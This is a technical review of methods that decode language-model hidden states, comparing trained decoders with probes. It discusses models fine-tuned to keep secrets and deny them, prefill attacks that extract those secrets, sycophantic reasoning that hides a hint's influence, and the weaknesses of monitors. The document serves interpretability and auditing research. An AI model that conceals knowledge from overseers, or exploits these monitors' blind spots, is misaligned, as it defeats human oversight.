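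Another test gives the oracle hidden states from identical tokens that followed different earlier text. Its answers should differ meaningfully between contexts. A decoder that recovers only the tokens at those positions will fail, but one that reconstructs part of the earlier text could still pass, because attention has carried information from that text into the states. Passing therefore rules out reading only the tokens themselves, but not text inversion in general.

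### PersonaQA: facts that only the target model knows

Testing whether a decoder's answers come from the target model's knowledge or its own requires a target and a decoder with different knowledge. Li and colleagues tried using a decoder from another model family, training LIT on Ministral to read Llama's states, but it scored only 0% to 20% on the six relations, compared with 41% to 84% for LIT on Llama. They say insufficient training may be the cause.

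They instead taught the target model facts that the decoder didn't have. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They had other language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and fine-tuned the target model on these 36,000 texts. It has three versions:

- In the original version, the attributes fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and follows cricket.
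- In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the same names have other people's attributes. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and his sport is skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the names and attributes are both invented. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

The test's source text was "My name is", followed by the person's name. The decoder had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for x". The text contains none of the answers, and on the Shuffled and Fantasy versions the decoder's own knowledge shouldn't help either. The table gives percentage accuracy on Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

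| Version | Text-only baseline | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| PersonaQA-Shuffled | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| PersonaQA-Fantasy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the original version, LIT named the right country in 72% of cases, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. Shuffling the attributes reduced LIT's score to 3%, so its lead over the baseline is weak evidence of privileged information. Most of the Patchscope's remaining score on the Shuffled version comes from sports and board games. Li and colleagues show that many attempts at a short list of common answers can produce similar results by chance in these categories.

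When LIT's answers for the Shuffled model were scored against the original attributes, which this model had never learned, LIT got 94% of the countries right. If the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, LIT still usually answered Pakistan, so it was inferring the country from the name.

The results on Ministral show that beating a text-only baseline isn't enough to establish privileged information. LIT named the correct country for every person in the original version, while the baseline scored 3%, mostly because it refused to answer or ran out of tokens. On the Shuffled version, LIT's score for country fell to 1%. When a baseline fails because of its answering style, a decoder that only guesses well can appear to be reading the hidden state.

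The zeros on the Fantasy version are harder to interpret than the Shuffled results. To answer "Zephyrball", a decoder must produce a made-up word that it has never seen. The target model learned the word during fine-tuning, but the decoder's upper layers may be unable to turn even a clear representation of it into the right tokens. A zero could therefore mean that the decoder failed to read the fact, or that it read the fact but couldn't put it into words. The Shuffled version avoids this problem because its answers are ordinary words such as "France", and the decoders still mostly failed.

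The fact may also have been missing from the hidden state. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the Fantasy facts. When they asked it directly, it got between 50% and 92% of the answer tokens right. But the sentence "My name is Gravos Brixuna" contains no question, and the model may retrieve the country only after a question about it. In that case, the states at the name wouldn't contain the country for a decoder to find. A linear probe could help check this, but 72 people with many different attributes provide too few examples to train one.

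### A decoder that has learned the facts

Li and colleagues therefore made a larger Fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The target model learned about all 200 people. For each attribute, the researchers trained a logistic probe on the model's layer-15 states for 160 people and tested it on the other 40.

This time they also fine-tuned the decoder, before its LIT training, on the biographies and interviews of some of the 200 people. None of them were in the test, so the decoder should have known words like "Zephyrball" but not the facts in question.

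A further test applied the same decoder to an ordinary Llama model that had never seen any of these facts. If the decoder reported only what was in the hidden states, it should score zero. The table shows the scores on both tests in per cent, alongside the target model's own accuracy on direct questions.

| Attribute | Target model asked directly | Probe | LIT | Patchscope | LIT, untaught target | Patchscope, untaught target |
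|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 18 | 20 | 18 | 12 | 24 |
| Food | 91 | 38 | 25 | 35 | 45 | 38 |
| Drink | 78 | 30 | 33 | 33 | 28 | 34 |
| Music genre | 79 | 20 | 23 | 47 | 23 | 42 |
| Sport | 97 | 25 | 15 | 34 | 26 | 35 |
| Board game | 79 | 20 | 28 | 43 | 28 | 50 |
| Mean | 74 | 25 | 24 | 35 | 27 | 37 |

LIT and the probe are nearly tied on average. With only 40 people in the test set, a score of 25% on one attribute has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between them on single attributes mean little. The Patchscope's higher average isn't comparable because it again had many attempts per question.

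Both decoders scored slightly higher on the model that lacked the facts than on the one that had them. Li and colleagues conclude that the decoders' answers come from their own knowledge instead of the target model's. The two tests may differ, because Li and colleagues describe the names in the second test as ones the decoder had already learned. But the scores provide no evidence that the target model's knowledge helped.

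Guessing could account for much of this. If ten answers are equally common, a random guess is right 10% of the time. If some are more common than others, always guessing the most common one is right more often, but Li and colleagues don't report how often. The decoders' accuracy may therefore have risen from 0% to between 24% and 35% after fine-tuning because they learned the list of possible answers, not because they learned to read the hidden states.

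The probe's results leave it unclear how much information the states contain. Its average accuracy of 25% is above the 10% for random guessing, but it was trained on only 160 people, each represented by 4,096 numbers, and the optimiser ran for five iterations. On sport, the target model got 97% right when asked directly, while the probe got 25%. Either the states at the name contained little about the person's sport, or the probe was too poorly trained to find it.

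Another experiment used a version of the description prompt from *Patchscopes* to ask for a person's attributes, and separately varied whether the target model and the decoder had learned the shuffled facts. When neither had learned them, accuracy was between 1% and 3% at each of the first ten layers. Accuracy was 2% to 3% when only the target model had learned them, and reached 35% when both had. The experiment would be more conclusive if the results table also included a decoder that had learned the facts paired with a target model that hadn't.

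When Li and colleagues reversed the task, the decoder did recover some knowledge that only the target model had. The source text listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". The target model had learned which name went with these attributes, but the decoder had learned only the unshuffled version. At the last two layers tested, the decoder's output contained part of the right name in 14% of cases, but never the full name. When the target model had also learned only the unshuffled version, the figure was 0%.

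Li and colleagues attribute this result to next-token prediction. The target model is about to output the person's first name, so the states near the top of the network already represent it, and a decoder that began as the same model can complete the prediction. They suggest using the logit lens directly for this purpose. In this case, then, patching recovered the kind of information that a lens can read without a second run.

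### Activation Oracles on a rebuilt PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues got a more favourable result with decoders that had broader training. The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so they built their own Shuffled version with advice from PersonaQA's creators. It describes 100 people, none of whom keeps an original attribute. They fine-tuned the target models on 500 texts per person. The decoders had learned to read the original models' states but had never received any from the fine-tuned models.

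The source text was again "My name is" followed by the name, and the oracle answered open questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?". The untrained decoder answered about 5% correctly. With the full training data, accuracy on the open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B) rose to about 14%. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle reached 35%.

The facts were absent from the source text and from the oracle's training, and the names gave no clue to the attributes, so the improvement is evidence that trained decoders can recover some privileged information. Many answers occur only three to five times among the 100 people, so always giving one of these answers would be right about 3% to 5% of the time, close to the untrained decoder's score. More common answers, perhaps for sports, might let a trained oracle gain a few points by guessing. A text-only baseline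 on the same names would measure this gain, but Karvonen and colleagues compare the oracles with the untrained decoder. Scoring the answers against the unshuffled attributes, as in the earlier study, would be another useful check.

It isn't clear why Claude Haiku 3.5 did so much better. All its training mixtures gave similar results, so the greater variety of training data doesn't explain it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest one possible cause is its oracle's different setup, in which training adjusted all the model's weights and used states from only one middle layer. They add that Claude may also have learned the facts differently during fine-tuning.

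A score of 14% is also hard to judge without knowing how much the hidden states contain. The rebuilt dataset has only three to five examples per answer, too few to train a probe that could estimate the maximum score. Karvonen and colleagues refer to the 25% that probes reached in the 200-person dataset, but that figure is a poor guide to the maximum here. It comes from a different model with invented answers and a weakly trained probe, and the Haiku oracle scored above it.

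The target models' accuracy also depended on the question format. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may not represent the facts robustly, which would partly explain the oracles' low scores. Yet on Llama and Qwen, the oracles answered the yes-or-no questions better than the fine-tuned models did. The hidden states apparently contained information that the models failed to use in this format, so a model's poor score doesn't show that its hidden states lack the fact.

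## Recovering secret words from fine-tuned models

PersonaQA doesn't show whether a model retrieves a person's favourite sport when the text contains only the person's name. A model that gives hints about a secret word, however, has to use that word to choose the hints, so its hidden states should represent it at least some of the time. The word also never appears in the text, so a decoder can't find it by text inversion alone.

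### The secret-keeping models

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it:

- Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about one word, such as "gold", without saying it. The training data for each word consisted of 300 conversations with clues and guesses, plus 150 examples in which the model refuses to reveal the word.
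- User Gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) but deny knowing the user's gender. In one training example about iron intake, the female version recommends 18 mg a day and the male version 8 mg.
- The Secret Side Constraint model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request together with an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. If the instruction is to write like a telegram, the model does so, but it won't reveal what the code says.

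Taboo is the clearest test of the three. A guess about gender is right half the time. The side constraint appears in the text in encoded form, and Llama can decode some Base64 even without fine-tuning, so a decoder built from Llama might recover the string by text inversion and then decode it.

The original Taboo models hide "gold", "moon" and "flag". Later experiments used up to 20 words, with a separate fine-tuned model for each. In the first draft, described in a summary also called *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, tools that read hidden states beat all others in one of the three settings. Cywiński and colleagues later found that training on a small dataset had biased the Taboo models' hidden states towards the secret word, which made these tools look unrealistically good. They retrained the Taboo and User Gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in,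 and the scores below come from those models.

### How a logit lens produces a guess

The logit lens gives a ranking of tokens. To turn this ranking into an answer, Cywiński and colleagues used a second, smaller language model, which they call the auditor. The procedure for Taboo is as follows.

1. Send the Taboo model a prompt that demands the secret word, and record the reply, which is usually a refusal.
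2. Take the hidden states after layer 32 of 42, at the template tokens that open the model's turn. Models often store information about the assistant's role at these positions.
3. Apply the logit lens and keep the 100 most probable tokens.
4. Give the auditor, Gemma 3 4B, the prompt, the reply and the 100 tokens. Its instructions are to ignore fragments and symbols, and to rely on the tokens if the reply is a refusal.
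5. Let the auditor make one guess.

This works well when the user asks for a clue. In one example, the model describes its word as both a metal and a colour, and "gold" is at the top of the token list, while translations into several languages appear further down. On such prompts, the tokens raise the auditor's accuracy from 42% to 84%. Tokens from the original Gemma 2, which has no secret word, lower it to 19%, so the improvement comes from the fine-tuned model's states.

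On prompts that ask for the word directly, the tokens raise accuracy only from 1% to 4%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse these prompts without representing the word at all. The low score therefore reflects the choice of prompts more than the quality of the logit lens.

For the Secret Side Constraint, a close relative of the logit lens worked best. It ranks each token $v$ by the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the token's input embedding $E_v$:

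$$\cos(h, E_v) = \frac{h \cdot E_v}{\|h\|\,\|E_v\|}$$

Like the embedding lens that Kaplan and colleagues used on split words, this method detects the word at the current position rather than the next token. Llama seems to decode the instruction piece by piece. For instance, the method shows a strong signal for "demonstrate" at the position where the code for that word is complete. The auditor guesses words for each position and assembles them into five candidate instructions. GPT-4.1 then rates how similar each candidate is to the real instruction, and the highest rating is used as the score. The percentages for this task are average similarity ratings, not shares of exact answers.

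On User Gender, sparse autoencoders did best. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of the many thousands they have learned. Cywiński and colleagues found the features that were active in the hidden states of first-person pronouns but rare elsewhere, and gave the auditor short descriptions of them that other researchers had already written. The lens was less useful because its token lists often contained words for both genders.

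The following table gives results on direct prompts, in per cent. The last row comes from Karvonen and colleagues.

| Information the auditor receives | Taboo | Secret Side Constraint | User Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit-lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens by embedding similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse-autoencoder descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
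| Completion of a prefilled reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Completion of a prefilled user turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |
| Activation Oracle (no auditor) | 21 | 59 | 97 |

The two prefill methods are black-box, meaning they don't use hidden states. The researcher writes the beginning of a confession, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In the second method, the researcher starts the user's next message instead, because the model has learned to keep the secret mainly in its own role.

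Both methods nearly solve two of the tasks but mostly fail on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning suppressed the secret word as an English token. When they asked for the word in another language and prefilled the reply, the model revealed it far more often, so black-box methods can do better than 7.2% on Taboo.

### How an Activation Oracle is built

An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights. The training data comprise about a million examples of three kinds:

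- 64,000 questions about a conversation's system prompt, the instructions that a chat model receives before the user's first message. These come from the dataset by Pan and colleagues. A typical question asks what tone the assistant uses.
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- 600,000 context-prediction examples. The oracle receives one or more hidden states from a web page or a chat and has to produce the tokens just before or after them. This task needs no labels, so a researcher can generate any amount of data for it.

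The oracle is trained on hidden states taken 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the original model's layers. None come from a fine-tuned copy, so the training data includes no hidden states from the secret-keeping models. The Gemma oracle took about 12 hours to train on a single GPU.

The oracle rescales each inserted state $v$ to the length of the placeholder's state $h$ before adding the two, so only the direction of $v$ affects the result. If $v$ and $h$ are at right angles, the sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $h$. The oracle can therefore take states from different layers, or differences between states, without further rescaling.

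Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's state, as LIT does. During training, the states at the placeholders grew to 100,000 times their normal length by the time they reached the injection point. Adding the vectors to the state instead fixed this. On Llama, injecting after the first layer lowered the scores on the three evaluations by 1 to 11 points.

In the secret-keeping tests, the oracle receives a direct question along with the middle-layer states of the whole prompt. For Taboo, the question is "What is the secret word in this text?"

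### What the oracle's lead consists of

Karvonen and colleagues report that on all three tasks the oracle outperforms every earlier method that reads hidden states. The black-box methods still score much higher than the oracle on the Secret Side Constraint (97% against 59%) and about the same on User Gender.

The 17-point lead over the logit lens on Taboo, the most striking result, compares figures from different experiments. Karvonen and colleagues took the logit lens's 4% from the earlier study, which averaged over three words. For their own test, they describe a set of 20 Taboo models. The lens read layer 32, about three quarters of the way up Gemma 2 9B, whereas the oracle read the middle layer. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle states from 75% depth instead, its scores fell on all three tasks.

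The choice of layer may matter a great deal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) tested every layer of four models with 20 secret words and found that oracles could read the word only in a band of several consecutive layers, whose position differed between models. A lens applied to a layer outside the band could fail for that reason alone. The original researchers chose layer 32 by testing, but a layer that works for the lens may not work for the oracle.

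The choice of tokens has an equally large effect. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4% on Taboo using the whole prompt and 21.6% using only the token that opens the model's turn. The second score is about the same as the 21% that the fully trained oracle got using the whole prompt. The fully trained oracle also did better with the single token.

The oracle's success shows that at least some of the states on direct prompts represent the secret word, even though the model refuses to say it. An oracle that always gave the same answer would score 5% across 20 equally weighted words, so default guesses are unlikely to explain the whole 21%. The lead on the Secret Side Constraint is weaker evidence because it is only 7 points, the oracle might decode the Base64 itself, and the result depends on how the researchers chose the question and cleaned up the answer.

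An auditor would also have to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that their oracles often guess wrongly and have not learned to express uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues addressed this by sampling ten answers from a newer oracle and accepting a word only if enough of them agreed. A stricter threshold made the accepted answers more reliable but left more cases without an answer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests whether training the oracle on Taboo models improves it, using 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B with five hidden words. The paper's subtitle suggests that this training has a harmful side effect, "concept-specific blind spots".

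### The untrained decoder on the same tasks

Karvonen and colleagues also ran the original model, without the decoder training, on the same question with the same injection. They call this baseline Patchscopes, and comparing the oracle with it shows how much the training contributes. They plot the baseline's scores without stating the numbers in the text, but their other results give a rough idea of them.

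The oracle trained only on system-prompt questions clearly beat the untrained decoder on all three tasks. That oracle was only about as good as the best earlier methods that read hidden states, and it scored 4.4% on Taboo from the whole prompt. The untrained decoder therefore probably scored no more than a few per cent on Taboo, and almost all of the oracle's 21% would come from training.

Which training data helped most depended on the model. On Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B, training on system-prompt questions alone also gave poor results, and most of the improvement came from the other two datasets, especially context prediction. The larger amount of data doesn't fully explain this improvement, because a mixture with context prediction still did better on most of the Qwen evaluations than one without it when both had 400,000 examples.

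The untrained decoder was a weak version of a Patchscope. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote target prompts for each task and tried many target layers, while Karvonen and colleagues used the oracle's prompt and a fixed layer. An untrained model has had no training on questions about vectors added to a row of question marks, so it may fail because of the format. Karvonen and colleagues suspect this happened in held-out classification, where the untrained decoder scored near chance. A token-identity prompt, which has the model only repeat what the state represents, would be a natural choice for a one-word secret. Without such a test, the oracle's lead shows only that training beats this one untrained setup, not that it beats patching in general.

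### Natural-language autoencoders

A newer type of trained decoder receives no questions at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural-language autoencoders in 2026. An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns a hidden state $h$ into a short paragraph, and the reconstructor turns the paragraph back into a vector $\hat{h}$. After a warm-up on synthetic descriptions, reinforcement learning trains the two together to minimise

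$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$$

The paragraph is the only thing that passes between them, so the verbaliser has to describe as much of the state as it can.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing autoencoders, without retraining them, to twelve Taboo models, one for each combination of four base models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and three secret words (moon, ship and snow). They generated a description at every token position for each model. The share of descriptions that named the secret word ranged from 14% to 27%.

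To control for text inversion, they gave identical prompts to the three Taboo models built on the same base model. None of the prompts contained any of the secret words. At these positions, the descriptions named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. Since the text was the same, the difference must come from the hidden states. The control also rules out the verbaliser simply mentioning "moon" often. Running the same control on the Activation Oracles would help show how much of their 21% comes from guessing.

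The oracle's 21% is not directly comparable with the autoencoder's 14% to 27%. The oracle figure is the share of direct questions answered correctly, while the autoencoder figure is the share of positions whose description, about 130 tokens long, contains the word. The verbaliser also receives no indication that anyone is looking for a secret word.

Suppose a prompt has 30 positions and the descriptions name "moon" at 20% of them. An auditor who reads all 30 sees the word six times and could probably identify it, since nothing in the prompt is about the moon. An auditor who reads one description at random has a 20% chance of seeing the word, and would still have to pick it out from the rest of the description. The same rate could therefore mean an accuracy below 20% or close to 100%, depending on how the auditor uses the descriptions. The base models, secret words and layers also differed.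 A fair comparison would give both decoders the same states and allow one final guess each.

### Decoding the difference between two models

An auditor who has both the fine-tuned model and the original can subtract one's hidden state from the other's at the same position in the same text:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

Subtracting one state from the other cancels most of what they represent about the text and leaves the effect of the fine-tuning. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave these differences to the autoencoders and recovered the secret word for most Taboo models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the Taboo models didn't have to generate any text.

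This works only if a decoder can interpret a difference, which is unlike the states it was trained on. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to queen", they subtracted the state for "man" from the sum of the states for "king" and "woman". At the most informative position, the descriptions named the expected fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

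Karvonen and colleagues used activation differences to audit models with a broader kind of hidden training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or the promotion of extreme sports, and ordinary chat made up half the data. They gave the oracle the differences from the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist, and asked it to describe "what is happening in this text". An agent based on GPT-5 read ten of the oracle's answers, questioned both models and proposed what the fine-tuning was about. A grader scored the proposal from 1 to 5.

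The oracle was compared with Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens, which combines an untrained Patchscope with steering. Steering means adding the activation difference to the model's hidden states while it generates text, then reading the output. Both tools averaged about 2 out of 5, slightly more than the black-box agents. The oracle needed no adjustment, while the Activation Difference Lens required about 100 runs per task to find the right steering strength.

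The tie may be due more to the scale than to the tools. A score of 2 means that the agent found the topic, such as finance, and a higher score requires noticing that something is wrong with the model. Only one of the six models, Qwen3-8B with the financial data, showed clear misalignment outside its topic, in 18% of its answers. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that 2 is close to the highest possible score. This seems too strong, because a score of 3 requires only the right topic and a hint that something is wrong. An agent that asked the other models for advice on their topic might still notice that the advice was dangerous. Either way, two tools that find only the topic get the same score, even if one describes the difference in much more detail. The result also doesn't separate the Patchscope's contribution from that of steering.

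Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried the autoencoders on a similar audit with three models based on Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoders did better than a black-box baseline but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models. Further training on differences improved their recovery of secret words, including words from Taboo models not used in that training.

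## Yes-or-no questions, where a probe can be trained

The secret-word experiments had no role for a linear probe, since training one requires knowing the candidate words in advance. Yes-or-no questions suit probes much better. They have only two labels, so the missing labels that kept the probe at or near zero on capitals and CEOs aren't a problem, and a researcher can often generate thousands of examples. Few experiments have compared verbal decoders with probes under these conditions, and in those the decoders at best matched the probes.

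### SelfIE on TextWorld

The program TextWorld generates text-based games for testing AI agents. Chen and colleagues used it to produce 12,900 short game transcripts, 9,500 for training probes and 3,400 for testing them. Each transcript describes a place and some actions, such as opening an antique trunk in a bedroom. It is paired with an object and two possible states, only one of which is true at the end, such as a wooden door that is closed rather than open.

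The model was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The source prompt began with an instruction to track the states closely because a question would follow, then gave the transcript and ended with the name of the object. Both readouts had to choose between the two options from the hidden state at this last mention.

For SelfIE, Chen and colleagues patched the state into a prompt that included the start of the model's reply. This opening was a promise to choose strictly between the two options, given in random order, followed by "I think the current state of" and the object's name. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the right option.

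The probe was not the usual logistic regression. Chen and colleagues ran the model on a sentence for each option, such as "wooden door is closed" and "wooden door is open", and stored the last-layer states $c_+$ and $c_-$ at the final token. The probe learns a matrix $W$ and picks the correct option if

$$c_+^{\top} W h^{\ell} > c_-^{\top} W h^{\ell}$$

Because the options enter as sentences and not as rows of a matrix, one probe can handle every object and state in the dataset.

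Chen and colleagues also balanced the data so that a probe given only the object or only the transcript could do no better than chance, which is 50%. SelfIE therefore couldn't score well just by assuming that doors are usually closed.

SelfIE was right in 60% to 80% of cases and did better with later source layers. This was about as accurate as a probe trained on 100 examples. Chen and colleagues also trained a probe on the full training set, but they show its accuracy only as a dashed line in a figure, without giving the number. The full-data probe presumably did better, since they claim parity only with the 100-example probe.

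They describe the result as recovering "60% - 80% of the information about entity state", which is too generous because guessing already gets half the answers right. If the errors are equally common for both options, an answer that is right with probability $a$ carries

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits of information, out of the one bit that a perfect answer carries. This comes to 0.03 bits at 60% accuracy and 0.28 bits at 80%.

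The 100-example probe is also a weak baseline. A hidden state in this model has 8,192 entries, so $W$ has about 67 million, and 100 examples leave nearly all of them undetermined. A decoder that matches this probe is useful to a researcher who has no labels. Measuring how much of the readable information SelfIE misses would require comparing it with the full-data probe.

SelfIE's score depends on how often the model follows instructions as well as how accurately it reads the state. The 70-billion-parameter model did not follow the instruction to choose one of the two options in 3.8% of its answers, the 13-billion version in 17.7% and the 7-billion version in 27.2%. Once Chen and colleagues removed these answers, the smaller models were about as accurate as the largest. A 7-billion-parameter model that is right in 75% of its valid answers would score only about 55% overall, close to the 50%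 expected from guessing. A probe always gives a valid answer, so it doesn't lose points this way.

Patching into a target layer below layer 20 (of 80) generally gave better results than patching higher up, probably because a late patch leaves too few layers to carry the information from the placeholder to the answer.

### Held-out classification

Karvonen and colleagues tested their Activation Oracles on seven yes-or-no datasets held out of training. The questions were whether a text is in a given language, whether a news item is about a given topic, whether a sentence has a singular or plural subject, whether a headline is about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China (one dataset each), and whether a historical figure is male. Each dataset has 250 examples, split about evenly between yes and no. For each example, the oracle received a single hidden state from near the end of the text and answered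 three differently worded versions of the question.

The oracles clearly beat the untrained decoder, which scored near chance on all tasks. They did about equally well with states from 25% to 75% of the way up the model, including depths not used in training. They did much worse with states from the bottom tenth. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored lower than one might expect, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to a learning rate that suited other tasks better.

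The oracles weren't trained on these datasets, but they were trained on some similar questions. The training data include questions such as "Does this text mention London?", which is close to asking whether a headline is about China, and questions about whether a text describes a man. An oracle can answer many of the headline questions by recovering one name from the text. Karvonen and colleagues trained mostly on single states because full sequences make text inversion easy in classification. But a single state near the end of a short headline can still represent who the headline is about.

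The TextWorld experiment supports their suspicion that the prompt format lowered the untrained decoder's scores, because an untrained model in that experiment answered two-way questions about a patched state well above chance when given a suitable prompt. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the untrained models that scored near chance included Llama 3.3 70B, which is as large as the model in the TextWorld test. Another possible cause of the near-chance scores is that the decoder tends to give the same answer to every question. On a balanced dataset, a decoder that always answers "no" scores exactly 50%, even if it gives "yes" a higher probability when "yes" is correct than when it isn't.

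Karvonen and colleagues report no probe scores for any of the seven datasets. Four of the datasets come from a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so labelled examples for training probes already existed. The experiment shows that training helps a decoder answer new yes-or-no questions, but without probe scores it doesn't show whether the trained decoder reads the state as well as a simple classifier would.

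### Sycophancy, with a probe for comparison

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) trained a probe. They tested the public oracle for Qwen3-32B on safety-related tasks, using hidden states from the middle layer. One task was detecting sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to agree with the user.

They selected about 200 prompts from Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, choosing those where a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the model's answer from A to B. The test used ten prompts with the hint and ten without. In the hinted cases, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) defended B without mentioning the user, so it didn't reveal the hint's influence. The oracle answered questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?"

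The oracle distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.60 when given the hidden states of the model's whole reply, where guessing gives 0.5. (The summary of the post gives 0.55.) It did worse at most other positions. A probe on the same hidden states reached 0.77.

The probe scored higher than the oracle, but the evidence for both scores is weak. Jakkli and colleagues measured the probe on its own training data and warn that the result may reflect memorisation. A linear probe with 5,120 inputs could separate 20 examples perfectly, for an AUROC of 1. The probe reached only 0.77, which suggests that they trained it on far more data points, perhaps one per token, or restricted it heavily. If each of the 20 replies counts as one case, the oracle's AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is compatible both with guessing and with a score close to the probe's.

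Bauer and colleagues later got a very different result on a similar sycophancy task, where the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question, which keeps accuracy at chance. But the oracle still gives "Yes" a relatively higher score when the model is being sycophantic, and AUROC reflects this because it depends only on how the cases rank.

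Bauer and colleagues conclude that this habit largely explains the near-chance results of Jakkli and colleagues. The explanation is incomplete, since Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUROC. It would hold if they computed the AUROC from the oracle's yes-or-no answers rather than from token probabilities, because an AUROC computed that way is the average of the accuracy on sycophantic and non-sycophantic cases, and always answering "No" gives 0.5. They don't specify which they used. Different models and the small sample could also account for part of the gap.

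The oracle's 0.83 and the probe's 0.77 come from different experiments, and the probe's score was measured on its training data, so they don't show that the oracle is better. A fair test would evaluate both on the same held-out replies.

### The same words in different contexts

Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether the oracle could tell when a model lacks information it needs. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact left out. For example, the complete problem might give a pool's length and width, and the incomplete one only its floor area. They took 54 segments of the model's reasoning that could appear in either version, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle only the hidden states of these segments.

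| Problem | Words of the segment | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third conditions have the same words in the segment but different earlier text, yet the oracle's answers agreed in 53 of 54 cases. Only the segment's words change between the second and third conditions, and the rate falls by 21 points. The oracle's answers therefore depended far more on the segment's words than on the earlier text. The oracle never named the missing fact in the 54 cases, although the post's summary counts one success.

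A probe would have been especially useful here. If a classifier could tell the complete problems from the incomplete ones using the states of identical words, the oracle would be missing information that the states contain. If it couldn't, the model might not represent the missing fact while writing "That means we only need to", and no readout could find it. Jakkli and colleagues didn't train a probe, and 54 segments would be few to train one on. They also counted the oracle's stated answers, so a preference for one answer could hide a weak signal, as it did in the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues.

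### Open-ended questions on the same model

The remaining tests used open-ended questions, and in several of them Jakkli and colleagues compared the oracle with a model that had only text.

For arithmetic problems without written reasoning, the oracle had to predict the answer just before the model gave it. It repeated the same few numbers, mostly 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but Jakkli and colleagues didn't check. A long number also takes several tokens, so the last state before the answer only has to represent the first one. A logit lens on the late layers would be the natural baseline for that token.

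The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning. At 2,300 such points, about 10% of its explanations were correct and specific. Jakkli and colleagues then removed the cases where a language model could give the explanation from the preceding text, which left about 5%. In 15 further cases, they changed the earlier reasoning but kept the words at the reading position. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in eight of them, each time by repeating a keyword from just before that position.

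The oracle picked the right reason out of four 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model given only the words at the same position. The test had 15 questions, so the oracle got ten right and the language model got seven, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion.

Much of the oracle's free text was impossible to score as right or wrong. A judge model classed 49.4% of its answers in one set as vague, and others were plainly invented. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as thinking about eggs laid by hens. Probes avoid such answers because they can only give a probability for a label. Restricting an oracle to yes-or-no questions also avoids them, but it removes the oracle's main advantage, the ability to answer in free text.

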